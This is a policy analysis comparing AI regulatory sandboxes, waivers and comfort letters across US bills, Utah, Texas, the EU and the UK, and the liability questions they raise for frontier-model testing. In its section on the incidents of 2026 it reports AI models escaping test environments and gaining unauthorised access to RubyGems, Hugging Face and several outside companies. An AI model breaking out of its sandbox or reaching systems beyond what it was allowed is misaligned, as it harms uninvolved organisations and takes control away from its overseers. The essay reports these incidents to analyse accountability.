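Supporters present the bill as a way to test AI under clear safeguards, and they have a good case when it comes to injured customers. Nobody could waive a consumer's existing right to sue for actual damages or a court order. Companies would also have to tell customers on a public website that the product might not work as intended and that the company remained liable for losses. The bill therefore protects injured customers better than an ordinary waiver does, and the company testing the AI financial adviser would choose basic care, as it did with a no-action letter.

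The clause covers only actual damages and court orders, whereas some consumer laws also let people claim fixed sums without proving a loss. It also covers only consumers, so a pedestrian hit by a test vehicle would have to rely on state negligence law, which the bill does not change.

The government would give up more. As long as the company kept to its written agreement, no authority could bring a civil or criminal case against it under the waived rule, and no agency could fine it or suspend its licence for breaking that rule. Other rules and other criminal laws would still apply.

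The company would have 72 hours to report any incident that harmed a consumer's health, caused economic damage or involved an unfair practice. The 72 hours would start when the incident happened, not when the company discovered it, so a company could miss the deadline before noticing the problem. It would also have to report 40 days after the waiver began, around the halfway point and 30 days before the end. OSTP would tell Congress each year who held waivers, what harm had resulted and how many consumers the waivers had affected.

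A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. OSTP would have to renew it unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and failed to correct the breach. OSTP could revoke a waiver only for a breach of the agreement, after giving the company at least 30 days to correct it. The bill contains no separate power to revoke a waiver because a product has proved dangerous even though the company complied. An agency that wanted this power would have to insist on it as a term of the agreement.

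Courts could review a revocation, which settles in advance the question the PredictIt case raised. They could also review an agency's recorded decision to approve a waiver, which would help outsiders, who can rarely challenge a no-action letter. If the agency had approved by silence, however, there would be no recorded decision, and a challenger would need another basis for the case.

### From temporary waivers to repeal

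Each year OSTP would also send Congress a list of rules that it thought should be repealed or amended based on the tests. Both chambers could then act by simple majority under a fast procedure that rules out a filibuster. Americans for Tax Reform, which campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, liked the idea of a list of "every dumb rule standing in the way".

Supporters argue that a sandbox should work this way, because regulators learn which rules are unnecessary and lawmakers act on the evidence. BSA, a software trade group, described sandboxes as a way for government and industry to work together on evaluating AI. But OSTP could list a rule for repeal "for any reason", with only a brief rationale, even if no company had tested anything with that rule waived. This lends support to *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026), in which the Center for American Progress,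 a left-leaning think tank, calls the bill an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation".

The tests might not be very informative. A rule against a rare disaster could look useless after two years without one, and companies that had profited from a waiver would supply most of the evidence. The committee's list of endorsements overstates support for this design. Microsoft, for example, promised only to work with the committee on the bill, and BSA welcomed the discussion of sandboxes without endorsing these terms.

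### The AI Innovation Labs in the CLARITY Act

The other federal proposal covers only financial companies. It is section 10509 of the CLARITY Act, a much larger cryptocurrency bill, and was added in the Senate text of July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026). It derives from the U.S. Congress' *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025), a bill that two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced in July 2025. That bill's stated purpose was to let companies experiment with AI "without expectation of enforcement actions".

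The U.S. Senate's *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026) lists six agencies that would set up labs: the Federal Reserve, the CFPB, and the regulators of national banks, deposit insurance, credit unions and housing finance.

On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on a motion to take up the CLARITY Act, which needed 60 votes to pass (EconoTimes, *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback*, 2026). Most of the opposition came from Democrats, joined by a handful of Republicans (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). Many Democrats had made their support depend on ethics rules about President Trump's crypto businesses (Crypto in America, *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote*, 2026), so the vote is weak evidence of what senators think about the bill's AI labs.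 The bill had still not passed by 14 November (Daodu, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026), and it will lapse if Congress does not finish it before January. In June 2026 a House committee passed its own version of the labs as a separate bill, which faces the same deadline.

A bank that wanted to use a lab would propose an "alternative compliance strategy", which names a regulation and offers another way to comply with it. The bank would also explain how the project served the public or widened access to finance, how it improved efficiency or competition, and why it posed no risk to the financial system. The agency would have to approve any application that was "more likely than not" to meet the requirements, even one with a 45 per cent chance of failing them.

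In *Sandbox or Quicksand*, a critique for Americans for Financial Reform, Woodall (2026) objects that a model can change after approval, so a project that probably met the requirements at first may later fail them. The 2025 bill treated an application as approved if the agency had not decided within 240 days. Woodall's detailed list of faults in the 2026 versions includes no such clause.

During the test, the agency could enforce the rule only as the approved strategy allowed. Under the 2025 bill, other financial regulators generally could not enforce it at all. The protection would not cover fraud or unsafe banking practices. To stop a project that had become dangerous, the agency would have to ask a federal court for an injunction, for example on the grounds of "immediate danger to consumers or investors". Woodall argues that software can do widespread harm before a judge rules. The House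 version also lets an agency order a company to stop, but only if the harm is "unmitigable or irreparable". By contrast, the CFPB could have ended an approval under its 2025 policy without going to court.

Woodall is less convincing on the limits regulators could impose at the start. An agency could add its own conditions to an approval, a power Woodall acknowledges but dismisses as meaningless. A cautious regulator could cap the number of customers or require monthly tests for discrimination. But the bill would not require any regulator to do so. It requires a test to last at least a year and sets no maximum.

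A coalition letter published by Americans for Financial Reform warned of "full waivers of civil rights, consumer, and investor protection laws", but the 2025 bill would let a company seek relief only from a regulation. A lender, for example, would still have to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself. Woodall reads the 2026 versions as also restricting the enforcement of statutes, but elsewhere describes an application as a request to waive or modify "an identified regulation". Relief from regulations alone would still matter, because they usually contain the detailed duties that examiners check.

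The 2025 bill restricted only the financial regulators and did not mention lawsuits by customers or states, so they could presumably still sue. But the company would argue that it could not have broken a rule that its regulator had waived. A lender with an approval from an authorised CFPB official might also claim the safe harbour in the Truth in Lending Act. The SANDBOX Act's clause on consumer lawsuits would reduce this uncertainty.

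The public would learn little about the tests. Under the 2025 bill, agencies' annual reports to Congress would combine findings and omit the companies' names. Woodall aptly compares the waivers to no-action letters and wants agencies to publish applications for comment. This practice is uncommon for no-action letters, contrary to Woodall's suggestion, and that was one of the CFPB's reasons for refusing to take comments in 2016.

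On 31 July 2026, 78 civil rights, labour and consumer groups wrote to the Senate's leaders opposing section 10509, according to JURIST's *Coalition pushes US Senate to remove AI sandbox provisions from CLARITY Act* (2026). A coalition that included the AI Now Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union sent a second letter against the section, timed for the September vote, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026).

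Much of the critics' case is about moral hazard. Woodall argues that companies would keep the gains from AI while the public bore the risks. This is too sweeping, since companies would remain exposed to fraud cases and probably to some private claims. Woodall also argues that a bank might add AI to a product to qualify for a waiver. This is plausible wherever a rule is expensive to follow, because a project need only make "substantial use" of AI, a phrase the bill does not define.

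The CLARITY Act also contains a stricter scheme, a joint SEC-CFTC sandbox under section 10501. According to the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026), firms could stay for two years, or three at most, and would have to post information about their tests on a public website. If a firm broke the terms, the two agencies could expel it or order it to stop without going to court first. States could still prosecute fraud and apply their general consumer protection laws. The senators who drafted the bill could have put the same terms into section 10509.

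### Utah's agreements and an AI that prescribes

Utah already makes agreements with individual companies. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act (2024) created a state office that runs an AI "learning laboratory", separate from the state's legal services and general business sandboxes. A company in the laboratory can negotiate a regulatory mitigation agreement with the office and the agencies whose rules hinder its test. The agreement can reduce fines, allow time to correct a violation before any penalty, and specify when the company must compensate users. It also limits the test, including the number and type of users.

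Laws that the agreement does not modify continue to apply. The company must immediately report any incident that harms consumers or breaches their privacy, and the office can remove the company at any time and for any reason. The 2024 law set a term of twelve months, with one extension of up to twelve more. Because the state can end the agreement so easily, the company has a strong reason to behave but little certainty for a long project.

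In October 2026 a pilot began in Utah in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before it takes effect, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines. A new prescription is usually riskier than a renewal because nobody yet knows how the patient will respond.

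The early reviews would catch common mistakes but could miss rare ones. If the AI made a dangerous choice once in every 200 prescriptions, the chance of finding no such mistake would be 61 per cent in the first 100 prescriptions but only 8 per cent in the first 500. If the rate were one in 2,000, the physicians would have a 78 per cent chance of finding none in the first 500. The state has limited the danger mainly by its choice of product, since acne creams rarely do lasting harm and a patient can stop using them. The same schedule would be much less reassuring for heart drugs.

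Utah cannot waive federal law, and an agreement between a company and state agencies does not stop a patient from suing for negligence. But if the agreement allowed the company to prescribe without a doctor, the patient could no longer argue that doing so in itself broke state law.

### The Texas sandbox

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans a short list of uses, such as systems developed with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, and creates a sandbox. The state's Department of Information Resources runs the sandbox with a new AI council and the agencies whose rules are at issue. An approved company can test a system for up to 36 months without the licence it would otherwise need, and the department can extend the test for good cause.

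During the test, neither the state attorney general nor a state agency may punish the company for breaking a law that the programme has waived. The Act's own bans stay in force for everyone. Companies report every quarter on how the system performs, how they are reducing risks and what consumers think of it.

The Act, unlike the SANDBOX Act, lets the council or an agency recommend removing a company because its system poses an undue risk to public safety or welfare, even if the company has kept to its terms. Breaking federal law or a state law that is still in force is also a ground for removal.

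Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's bans, but an injured person should still be able to sue for negligence, because the sandbox provisions restrict the attorney general and state agencies and do not mention private plaintiffs. A claim that depended on a waived licensing law would be harder to win.

### Article 57 of the EU's AI Act

Article 57 of the AI Act (2024), the EU's main law on AI, requires each member state to have at least one sandbox, alone or jointly with others. A company agrees a plan with the national authority, which supervises the development and testing of its system before the system goes on the market. The Act's obligations still apply, but the authority imposes no fines for breaking them if the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. Fines under the Act can reach 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, so this is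 valuable relief.

Companies are exempt from fines under other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law took an active part in supervising the test and gave guidance on compliance. This gives companies a reason to involve other regulators early. It also prevents an authority from losing its power to fine merely because another was careless.

The company remains liable under EU and national law for any damage its experiment does to others, but how much this protects victims depends on those laws. In 2025 the Commission abandoned a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove fault, so many victims will have to show what went wrong inside a system they cannot inspect.

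Authorities also keep their power to correct violations. If testing reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must reduce it. If the company cannot, the authority can suspend or permanently end the test. The length of a test depends on the project's complexity, and the authority can extend it. When the test ends, the company receives a report on what it did and learned, which it can use to show that its product complies with the Act. National authorities send annual reports on incidents and lessons to the Commission's AI Office.

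Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the deadline to 2 August 2027 as part of a package of changes to the Act. The delay postpones any evidence on whether the relief from fines attracts companies or makes them careless.

On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a recommendation on common principles for sandboxes of all kinds, alongside its European Innovation Act. The recommendation would not bind member states, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, considers it a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Cruz's bill has a similar aim, but it would fast-track repeal proposals through Congress, while a recommendation has no comparable effect on EU law.

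### The UK's AI Growth Lab

In October 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology proposed an AI Growth Lab in a call for evidence. Existing UK sandboxes, such as the MHRA's AI Airlock, mostly help companies work within the law. In the Growth Lab, the government or a regulator could temporarily switch off or modify particular rules, for example in healthcare, transport or professional services. This would require legislation.

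The department suggested that either the government could supervise the lab's tests in every sector, or a lead regulator could take charge of each sandbox. Central supervision would suit a product that falls under several regulators, but it would move the decision away from the people who know the risks best and closer to ministers who want growth. The SANDBOX Act raises the same problem by allowing appeals to the White House.

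Under the proposal, the department intended to protect consumer rights, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property from any change. A company that broke its terms or created an unacceptable risk would have to stop testing and could face a fine. However, many rules that slow AI in medicine or transport are safety rules, so the lab's value would depend on how strictly ministers interpreted "safety". The government also asked whether it should have a quicker way to make successful changes permanent, which would raise the same worry about deregulation as the SANDBOX Act's annual list.

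### The schemes compared

| Scheme and status | What it relaxes | Who can still sue or prosecute | Supervision and reports | Length | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SANDBOX Act** (US bill) | Federal regulations and guidance | Consumers, for actual damages or a court order; any authority, under laws not waived | OSTP and the agency; incidents within 72 hours; regular reports | 2 years, renewable to 10 | Expiry, or revocation for an uncorrected breach |
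| **AI Innovation Labs** (US bill; details partly from the 2025 version) | Financial regulations, replaced by the company's own strategy | Regulators for fraud and unsafe practices; states and customers probably, with some claims in doubt | Financial regulators; anonymised reports to Congress | At least 1 year; no maximum | Agreed end date, or a court injunction |
| **Utah agreements** (in force) | State penalties and rules named in the agreement | Patients and customers; federal authorities; the state under other laws | State AI office and agencies; harm reported immediately | 12 months, plus one extension (2024 law) | Expiry, or removal at any time |
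| **Texas sandbox** (in force) | State licences and other waived state laws | Attorney general under the Act's bans; federal authorities; private plaintiffs under other laws | Department of Information Resources; quarterly reports | Up to 36 months, with extensions for good cause | Expiry, or removal for undue risk or unlawful conduct |
| **EU sandboxes** (deadline now August 2027) | Fines under the AI Act, and under other laws if their authorities took part | Anyone who suffers damage; authorities can still order corrections | National authority; annual reports to the AI Office | Depends on the project | Exit report, or suspension if a serious risk remains |
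| **UK AI Growth Lab** (plan) | Particular rules, for a limited time | Not settled in the 2025 proposal | Central government or a lead regulator | Time-limited; no length set | Expiry, or a stop for breach or unacceptable risk |

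## Do informal assurances reach the testing of the most capable models?

A company needs a comfort letter or a waiver only if some rule might forbid its test. Few rules have restricted the testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, so their developers have received few assurances like comfort letters. Public institutes test some of these models but do not approve them. The EU came closer to a comfort letter when it promised a year of leniency to developers that signed its code of practice. Its AI Act also exempts some pre-release research, though lawyers disagree about how much. In the United States, developers have asked for legal relief in return for cooperating with government tests.

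### What government testers promise

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. At the launch, the government wrote that the institute was not a regulator, which means it has no penalty to waive. The government also wrote that the institute's evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe", because it was unclear whether existing techniques could support such a verdict.

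The US Department of Commerce created a similar institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to new models before and after release. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and described it as industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing. When the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, they called their findings preliminary and noted that they had limited time and resources.

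These tests do not change the developer's legal duties, but they could affect a lawsuit. A developer accused of negligence could tell the court that it had let government experts examine the model, much as a seller of unregistered stock could point to a letter from SEC staff. But if the testers had warned of a danger and the developer had released the model anyway, victims could use the test report as evidence against it.

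Investors and customers may also read more into a test than the testers intended, as they did with Upstart's letter. An accurate press release about government testing can still leave readers thinking that the model passed. The institutes can correct this only by publishing their findings, but an institute that depends on voluntary access has some reason not to embarrass the companies that grant it.

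### A year of leniency in the EU

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has imposed duties on companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including losing control of a model, and report serious incidents. Thirteen independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that shows developers how to comply.

The European Commission wrote that its AI Office, which supervises these models, will assume good faith if signatories do not carry out every commitment immediately, and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". The Commission's *General FAQ* states only that the office "will not necessarily consider them to have broken" their commitments. In both versions the Commission offered to help signatories comply.

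This promise fits the definition of a comfort letter, except that the Commission addressed it to everyone who signed. It had little legal effect. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Commission could not take enforcement action against anyone before its powers began on 2 August 2026. The promise could matter only if the Commission later wanted to punish conduct from that first year. The guidelines suggest it did not plan to, since they describe fines for developers that were not fully compliant on 2 August 2026.

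The promise probably did more to win signatures. A speaker in a discussion published by Tech Policy Press said that the Commission first proposed the grace period in private meetings with developers and acknowledged it only after press reports. The speaker added that the Commission, as the models' future regulator, had a strong incentive to secure support for the code. A regulator that needs a company's signature is in a poor position to bargain over how strictly it will supervise that company.

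Signatories keep some advantages now that the year has ended. The Commission focuses on whether they follow the code and may reduce their fines if they do. Developers that have not signed can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. But signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. Only harmonised standards, the official EU technical standards that have yet to replace the code, will do that.

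The AI Office has also relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. It expects these discussions to intensify after August 2026 and plans to use its formal powers when they are not enough. This is ordinary enforcement discretion, and a company that expects several warnings before a fine will plan for a smaller penalty than the Act allows.

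### The incidents of 2026

According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares 2026), OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a public service for sharing software. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. In September Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

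OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews story cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more detail on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

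Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

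Both companies had signed the code, so they might try to rely on the leniency promised for the first year. Soares reports that OpenAI failed to file a report that the Act required on the RubyGems incident. Its lawyers could answer that the incident took place while the AI Office was promising not to reproach signatories. This would be a weak defence, because the promise was for companies that needed time to put new measures in place, and by May 2026 the duties had applied for nine months. In addition, EU courts protect a company's reliance on an official assurance only if the assurance was precise and unconditional, which is hard to argue about one that included the words "not necessarily".

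The leniency can't be blamed for the incidents either. The Commission could not have fined any developer before August 2026, whether or not the developer had signed, so the promise removed no penalty that companies faced at the time.

### Two readings of the research exemption

The companies have a better argument in the text of the Act. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(6) separately exempts models built and used solely for scientific research.

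On the narrow reading of the Act, the AI Office has no case, because the incidents happened during testing and the exemption mentions testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a company puts something on the market. He thinks applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions on which experts disagree. The Commission's broader view draws on the Act's preamble, which calls for measures along the "entire model lifecycle". Judges can use a preamble to help interpret an article, but not to override it.

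The European Commission told Soares that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. In its guidelines, the Commission treats every later stage of development, before or after release, as the same model. A company that sells a model must therefore have managed its risks during earlier tests too. One practical argument for this reading is that developers do much of their risk assessment before release, and a duty that began only on release day would miss the period when they can most easily fix a problem.

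*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) suggests reconciling the provisions by reading Article 2(8) as protecting only what happens before any deployment, even deployment inside the company. On this reading, once a developer builds a model into a system for its own staff to use, for example to write code, it has put that system into service, and the preamble then treats the model as being on the market. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, and wrote the paper before the incidents.

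This reading has a geographical gap, because the Act defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for use in the EU. A developer whose staff used a model only in California could argue that it had not put the model into service. Pistillo suggests other ways the Act could apply, such as when the system's output is used in the EU, but they depend on facts that outsiders seldom know.

Pistillo reads the exemption for scientific research narrowly. EU chemicals law distinguishes product development research from scientific research, which takes place on a small scale and under controlled conditions. If judges borrowed that distinction, testing a commercial model before launch would probably count as product development. A test that reached other organisations' computers would also be hard to describe as controlled. Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, since some purely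 scientific projects, such as CERN's particle collider, are enormous.

The Commission could also point out that Article 2(8) does not protect testing "in real world conditions". An AI agent that enters a real company's systems has left the laboratory. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to collect data and check compliance. This definition seems to describe a planned trial, so it fits an accident badly.

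The Commission's case is strong if the models were already on sale or in everyday use inside the companies, and much weaker if they were unreleased prototypes. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

Pistillo argues that companies often keep their most capable models for internal use, so a ruling that exempted unreleased models would leave the law covering the weaker models but not the stronger ones. After an incident, a company could also improve its legal position by abandoning the model, then use what it had learned to build the next one. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin similarly told Soares that a developer facing restrictions can say it has shut a model down and is using a different one.

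The code of practice does not close the gap. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to continue development only if the risks are acceptable. But the Commission says that the code creates no new obligations, so signing it cannot extend the Act to activities that Parliament left out. Legislators can add such obligations, as California did in Senate Bill 53 of 2025, which Pistillo cites. The law expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models internally.

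Developers have fewer obligations under the exemption than under any comfort letter. A company in an Article 57 sandbox must agree a plan with the authority and accept supervision in return for relief from fines, while an exempt developer does not have to give the AI Office a plan or a report. The regulator may learn of a dangerous test only if the company or a victim discloses it.

Other laws still apply to exempt research, including those against breaking into computers, and an organisation that a model has hacked can sue under national law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will not help that organisation, because it compensates individuals rather than companies, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and gives manufacturers a defence if they never released the product. Gori doubts that it should be enough for a developer to show that it did not want a model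 to escape, and asks whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent the escape.

### Proposals to trade testing for legal relief

In its March 2025 submission to the White House on a national AI plan, OpenAI complained that US states were considering 781 AI bills. It proposed a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government, possibly run by a redesigned US AI Safety Institute. In return, participating companies would receive protection from liability, including relief from state rules on the security of frontier models.

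There are good reasons to consider such a bargain. Federal testers can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that no state has, and fifty sets of state rules could conflict. Developers can also withdraw from voluntary testing at any time, so the government may need to offer them something to stay.

The public might get too little in return for this relief. Shavell's remedy for weak private claims was a standard that the regulator enforces, and testers who can only report their findings do not enforce one. If they found a serious danger and the company released the model anyway, victims would have lost some legal protection in exchange for a warning the company ignored. The bargain would be fairer if companies had to fix the problems testers found to get relief, but OpenAI's outline did not include this condition.

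SB 813, a California bill of 2025 that did not pass, would have let private organisations licensed by the state certify AI developers. Certified developers would have had a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The bill would have recreated a weakness of the credit rating business, in which companies choose and pay their assessors. A developer looking for a defence in court would have had little reason to pick the strictest certifier.

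In 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected frontier developers from liability for some of the worst accidents, such as those that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill, arguing that transparency should not free companies from accountability. Like a safe harbour, the bill would have removed these victims' claims against a developer that was merely careless.

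Some politicians have wanted to give relief without requiring testing. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted for a ten-year freeze on the enforcement of most state AI laws. Forty state attorneys general objected that this would leave people unprotected, since Congress had nothing to replace the state laws. The Senate removed the freeze by 99 votes to 1. The vote suggests that senators would want something substantial in return for overriding the states, though they might still accept some bargains.

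European critics of the current rules want to move in the opposite direction. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several research and advocacy groups point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that he wants clearer rules "to disincentivize corporate irresponsibility", but no ban on research.

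The economic case for a shield is also weaker for frontier models than for many other products. Henry and colleagues thought a shield could be justified when developers create benefits they cannot charge for, and frontier developers do create such benefits. But they are competing intensely, and Gori sees strong pressure on them to move quickly, so they need little encouragement to run more experiments.

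### Where the comparison with finance weakens

The victims of OpenAI's test in the summer of 2026 were not its customers. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and no disclosure to OpenAI's users could have protected it. When a bank tests a new loan, however, most of the people it might hurt have signed a contract with it, and a regulator can limit the harm by limiting the number of borrowers. A model in a closed test has no customers, so a cap on users would not have helped. The regulator would have to limit what the model could reach. Pandit suggested to Soares that regulators might restrict internet access until a developer has solved its safety problems.

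Outsiders also have more trouble suing than borrowers do. A borrower knows which company made the loan, but an organisation that finds an intruder in its systems may not know that the intruder was an AI model, or whose it was. In Shavell's terms, this lowers q, the chance that harm leads to a lawsuit. The developer is often the only one who knows, so private claims may depend on its disclosures, and the prospect of those claims gives it a reason not to disclose.

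The damage could also exceed what any company can pay. If a developer with $50 billion in assets caused an accident that did $500 billion of harm, the victims would recover only a tenth of their losses even if they all sued and won. A promise not to fine the developer would hardly change its incentives, as with the start-up that could never pay its fine, and might even leave more money for the victims. A promise not to stop a dangerous test would matter far more, because people can be protected from such a large loss only by preventing it.

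A frontier developer may be rich enough to cover the damage from a break-in at a few companies, and so behave like the cautious, well-capitalised sponsors of money market funds. But even the largest developer could not cover an accident many times larger than its assets, so for that risk it has the incentives of the sponsors that could not cover their funds' losses. Fines and lawsuits can therefore discourage incidents like those of 2026 and still be far too weak to deter developers from risking a catastrophe.

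Frontier models also change faster than regulators can review them. The CFPB could not keep up with Upstart's changes to a single lending model. A frontier developer may train a general-purpose model further, connect it to new tools and give it more independence. Each of these changes can create dangers that an earlier test could not have found.

The European Commission dealt with constant change by treating all these stages as one model. This works well for duties, because a company cannot escape them by renaming the next version, but an assurance given on the same basis would cover versions that no official had examined.

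## Which conditions keep a tester accountable?

A regulator that gives a company legal relief can attach conditions to replace the caution that the relief takes away. The CFPB's sandbox policy of January 2025 is a good place to start, because the agency wrote it in response to its own trouble with Upstart and Payactiv. The CFPB set nine conditions:

1. The applicant had to prove that its new product met an unmet consumer need.
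2. The agency would not approve a topic for one company alone.
3. It would invite the applicant's competitors to apply.
4. Recipients could not advertise the approval.
5. The agency would publish each application and take comments for 60 days.
6. It would generally turn away companies whose outside lawyers had once worked for the CFPB.
7. It would turn away companies that had faced an enforcement action in the past five years or were under investigation.
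8. The approval would end automatically if the product materially changed.
9. An applicant that gave false or misleading information could face prosecution.

Most of these conditions determine who gets an approval and what the public learns about it. Few of them affect how carefully a company runs its test, so the policy's terms on reporting and compensation matter at least as much.

### Choosing whom to approve

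The CFPB did not want to spend staff time on minor variations of existing products or on products designed to exploit gaps in the law. An applicant therefore had to show how consumers would benefit, and claiming that approval would widen access to its own product was not enough. This fits Henry and colleagues' argument for shielding products that greatly benefit others.

The condition's weakness is its vagueness. Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee (2025) complained that the agency had not defined an "untapped" need. Husch Blackwell asked whether a cheaper version of an overpriced product would qualify. Upstart's main argument was that its model approved more people at lower rates, but it could not have known whether that met the condition under this policy. The agency could have published examples of products that would pass and fail.

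Refusing to approve only one company answers the complaint that a letter picks winners. But a company that has found an unmet need may have no competitor ready to apply. Publishing the application also shows rivals the company's plans, which Husch Blackwell expected to deter companies from applying. If several companies get the same approval, a regulator's mistake reaches more customers, as the Ford letters reached a whole market.

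In May 2020 the CFPB approved a no-action letter template for small loans at the request of the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group. Bank of America then obtained its own letter based on the template, according to Compliance Alliance's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Isses No Action Letter to Facilitate Consumer Access*. Other banks could do the same without waiting for a rival. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) describes a broader proposal, sometimes called a "beach", which would give a safe harbour to everyone who sells a particular product. A beach removes favouritism, but the regulator loses the chance to examine each company first.

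Excluding recent offenders directly addresses adverse selection and gives other companies a further reason to obey the law. The Consumer Bankers Association was right to object to excluding companies that were only under investigation, since an investigation may find nothing. The condition also doesn't screen out new companies with no record and few assets, which may have the least reason to be careful.

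The ban on former CFPB lawyers is the hardest condition to defend. The agency feared that they would use old relationships to win special treatment, but it cited no case of this happening. The ban had no time limit and did not cover applicants' in-house lawyers. Richard Horn, a former CFPB lawyer, called it "most likely illegal" in National Mortgage News' *CFPB issues new fintech sandbox and no-action letter policy*. A public record of every meeting between applicants and staff would address the same fear with fewer drawbacks.

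### Checking what the company reports

A 60-day public comment period would have let outsiders challenge an applicant's account of its product before the CFPB approved the application. But the agency expected much of the information in applications to qualify as confidential, so commenters might have seen a description of a lending model without its variables or test results.

Upstart's case suggests that outsiders learn more by trying the product than by reading the paperwork. The Student Borrower Protection Center found the price gap between Howard and New York University graduates by comparing hypothetical applicants. A regulator could require every company in a test to let researchers make such comparisons throughout the test.

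Threatening to prosecute companies for false applications places no burden on honest ones, but it adds little because lying to a federal agency is already a crime. It also does not work against a company that has avoided looking for a danger, so the regulator has to name the safety tests that a company must run before it applies.

The sandbox policy required a company to report unexpected results once its test began, including any risk to consumers that materialised, whether or not the company had mentioned that risk in its application. It also required the company to allow inspections by CFPB examiners, as did the companion policy on no-action letters in the Federal Register (2025).

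Examinations make self-reporting more credible, since a company may otherwise play down bad news. Consumer Finance Monitor (2025) suggested that requiring them might discourage companies that the CFPB did not already supervise, and Husch Blackwell pointed out that a young company may lack the resources for regular examinations. A regulator could reduce the burden by examining only the product under test.

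The ban on advertising was a response to Payactiv's marketing and to the misreading of Upstart's letter. The CFPB called such advertising "inherently deceptive". Mayer Brown listed the ban among the terms that might lead companies to place little value on a letter. The loss of value is probably smaller than it looks, because the CFPB planned to publish its approvals, and a cautious bank or investor could still look one up. The ban would not have stopped trade associations and journalists from misreading an approval. The regulator can help prevent such misreading by never publishing a company's own test results as if they were official findings.

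### Compensation, lawsuits and insurance

The CFPB's sandbox approvals carried a safe harbour that took away customers' claims under three statutes. In return, the CFPB could require a company to promise compensation for substantial injuries that its product caused. The promise did not cover injuries that consumers could reasonably have avoided or that were outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A lender could have argued that cheaper loans for most customers outweighed the losses of a few. The policy gave consumers no rights of their own, so the CFPB would probably have had to enforce the promise for them.

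Suppose a firmer promise required the company testing the AI financial adviser to repay all $12 million of harm from an accident without waiting for customers to sue. The company would then expect to pay as much after an accident as it did when it faced both the fine and private claims, so it would take full care even though the regulator has given up its fine.

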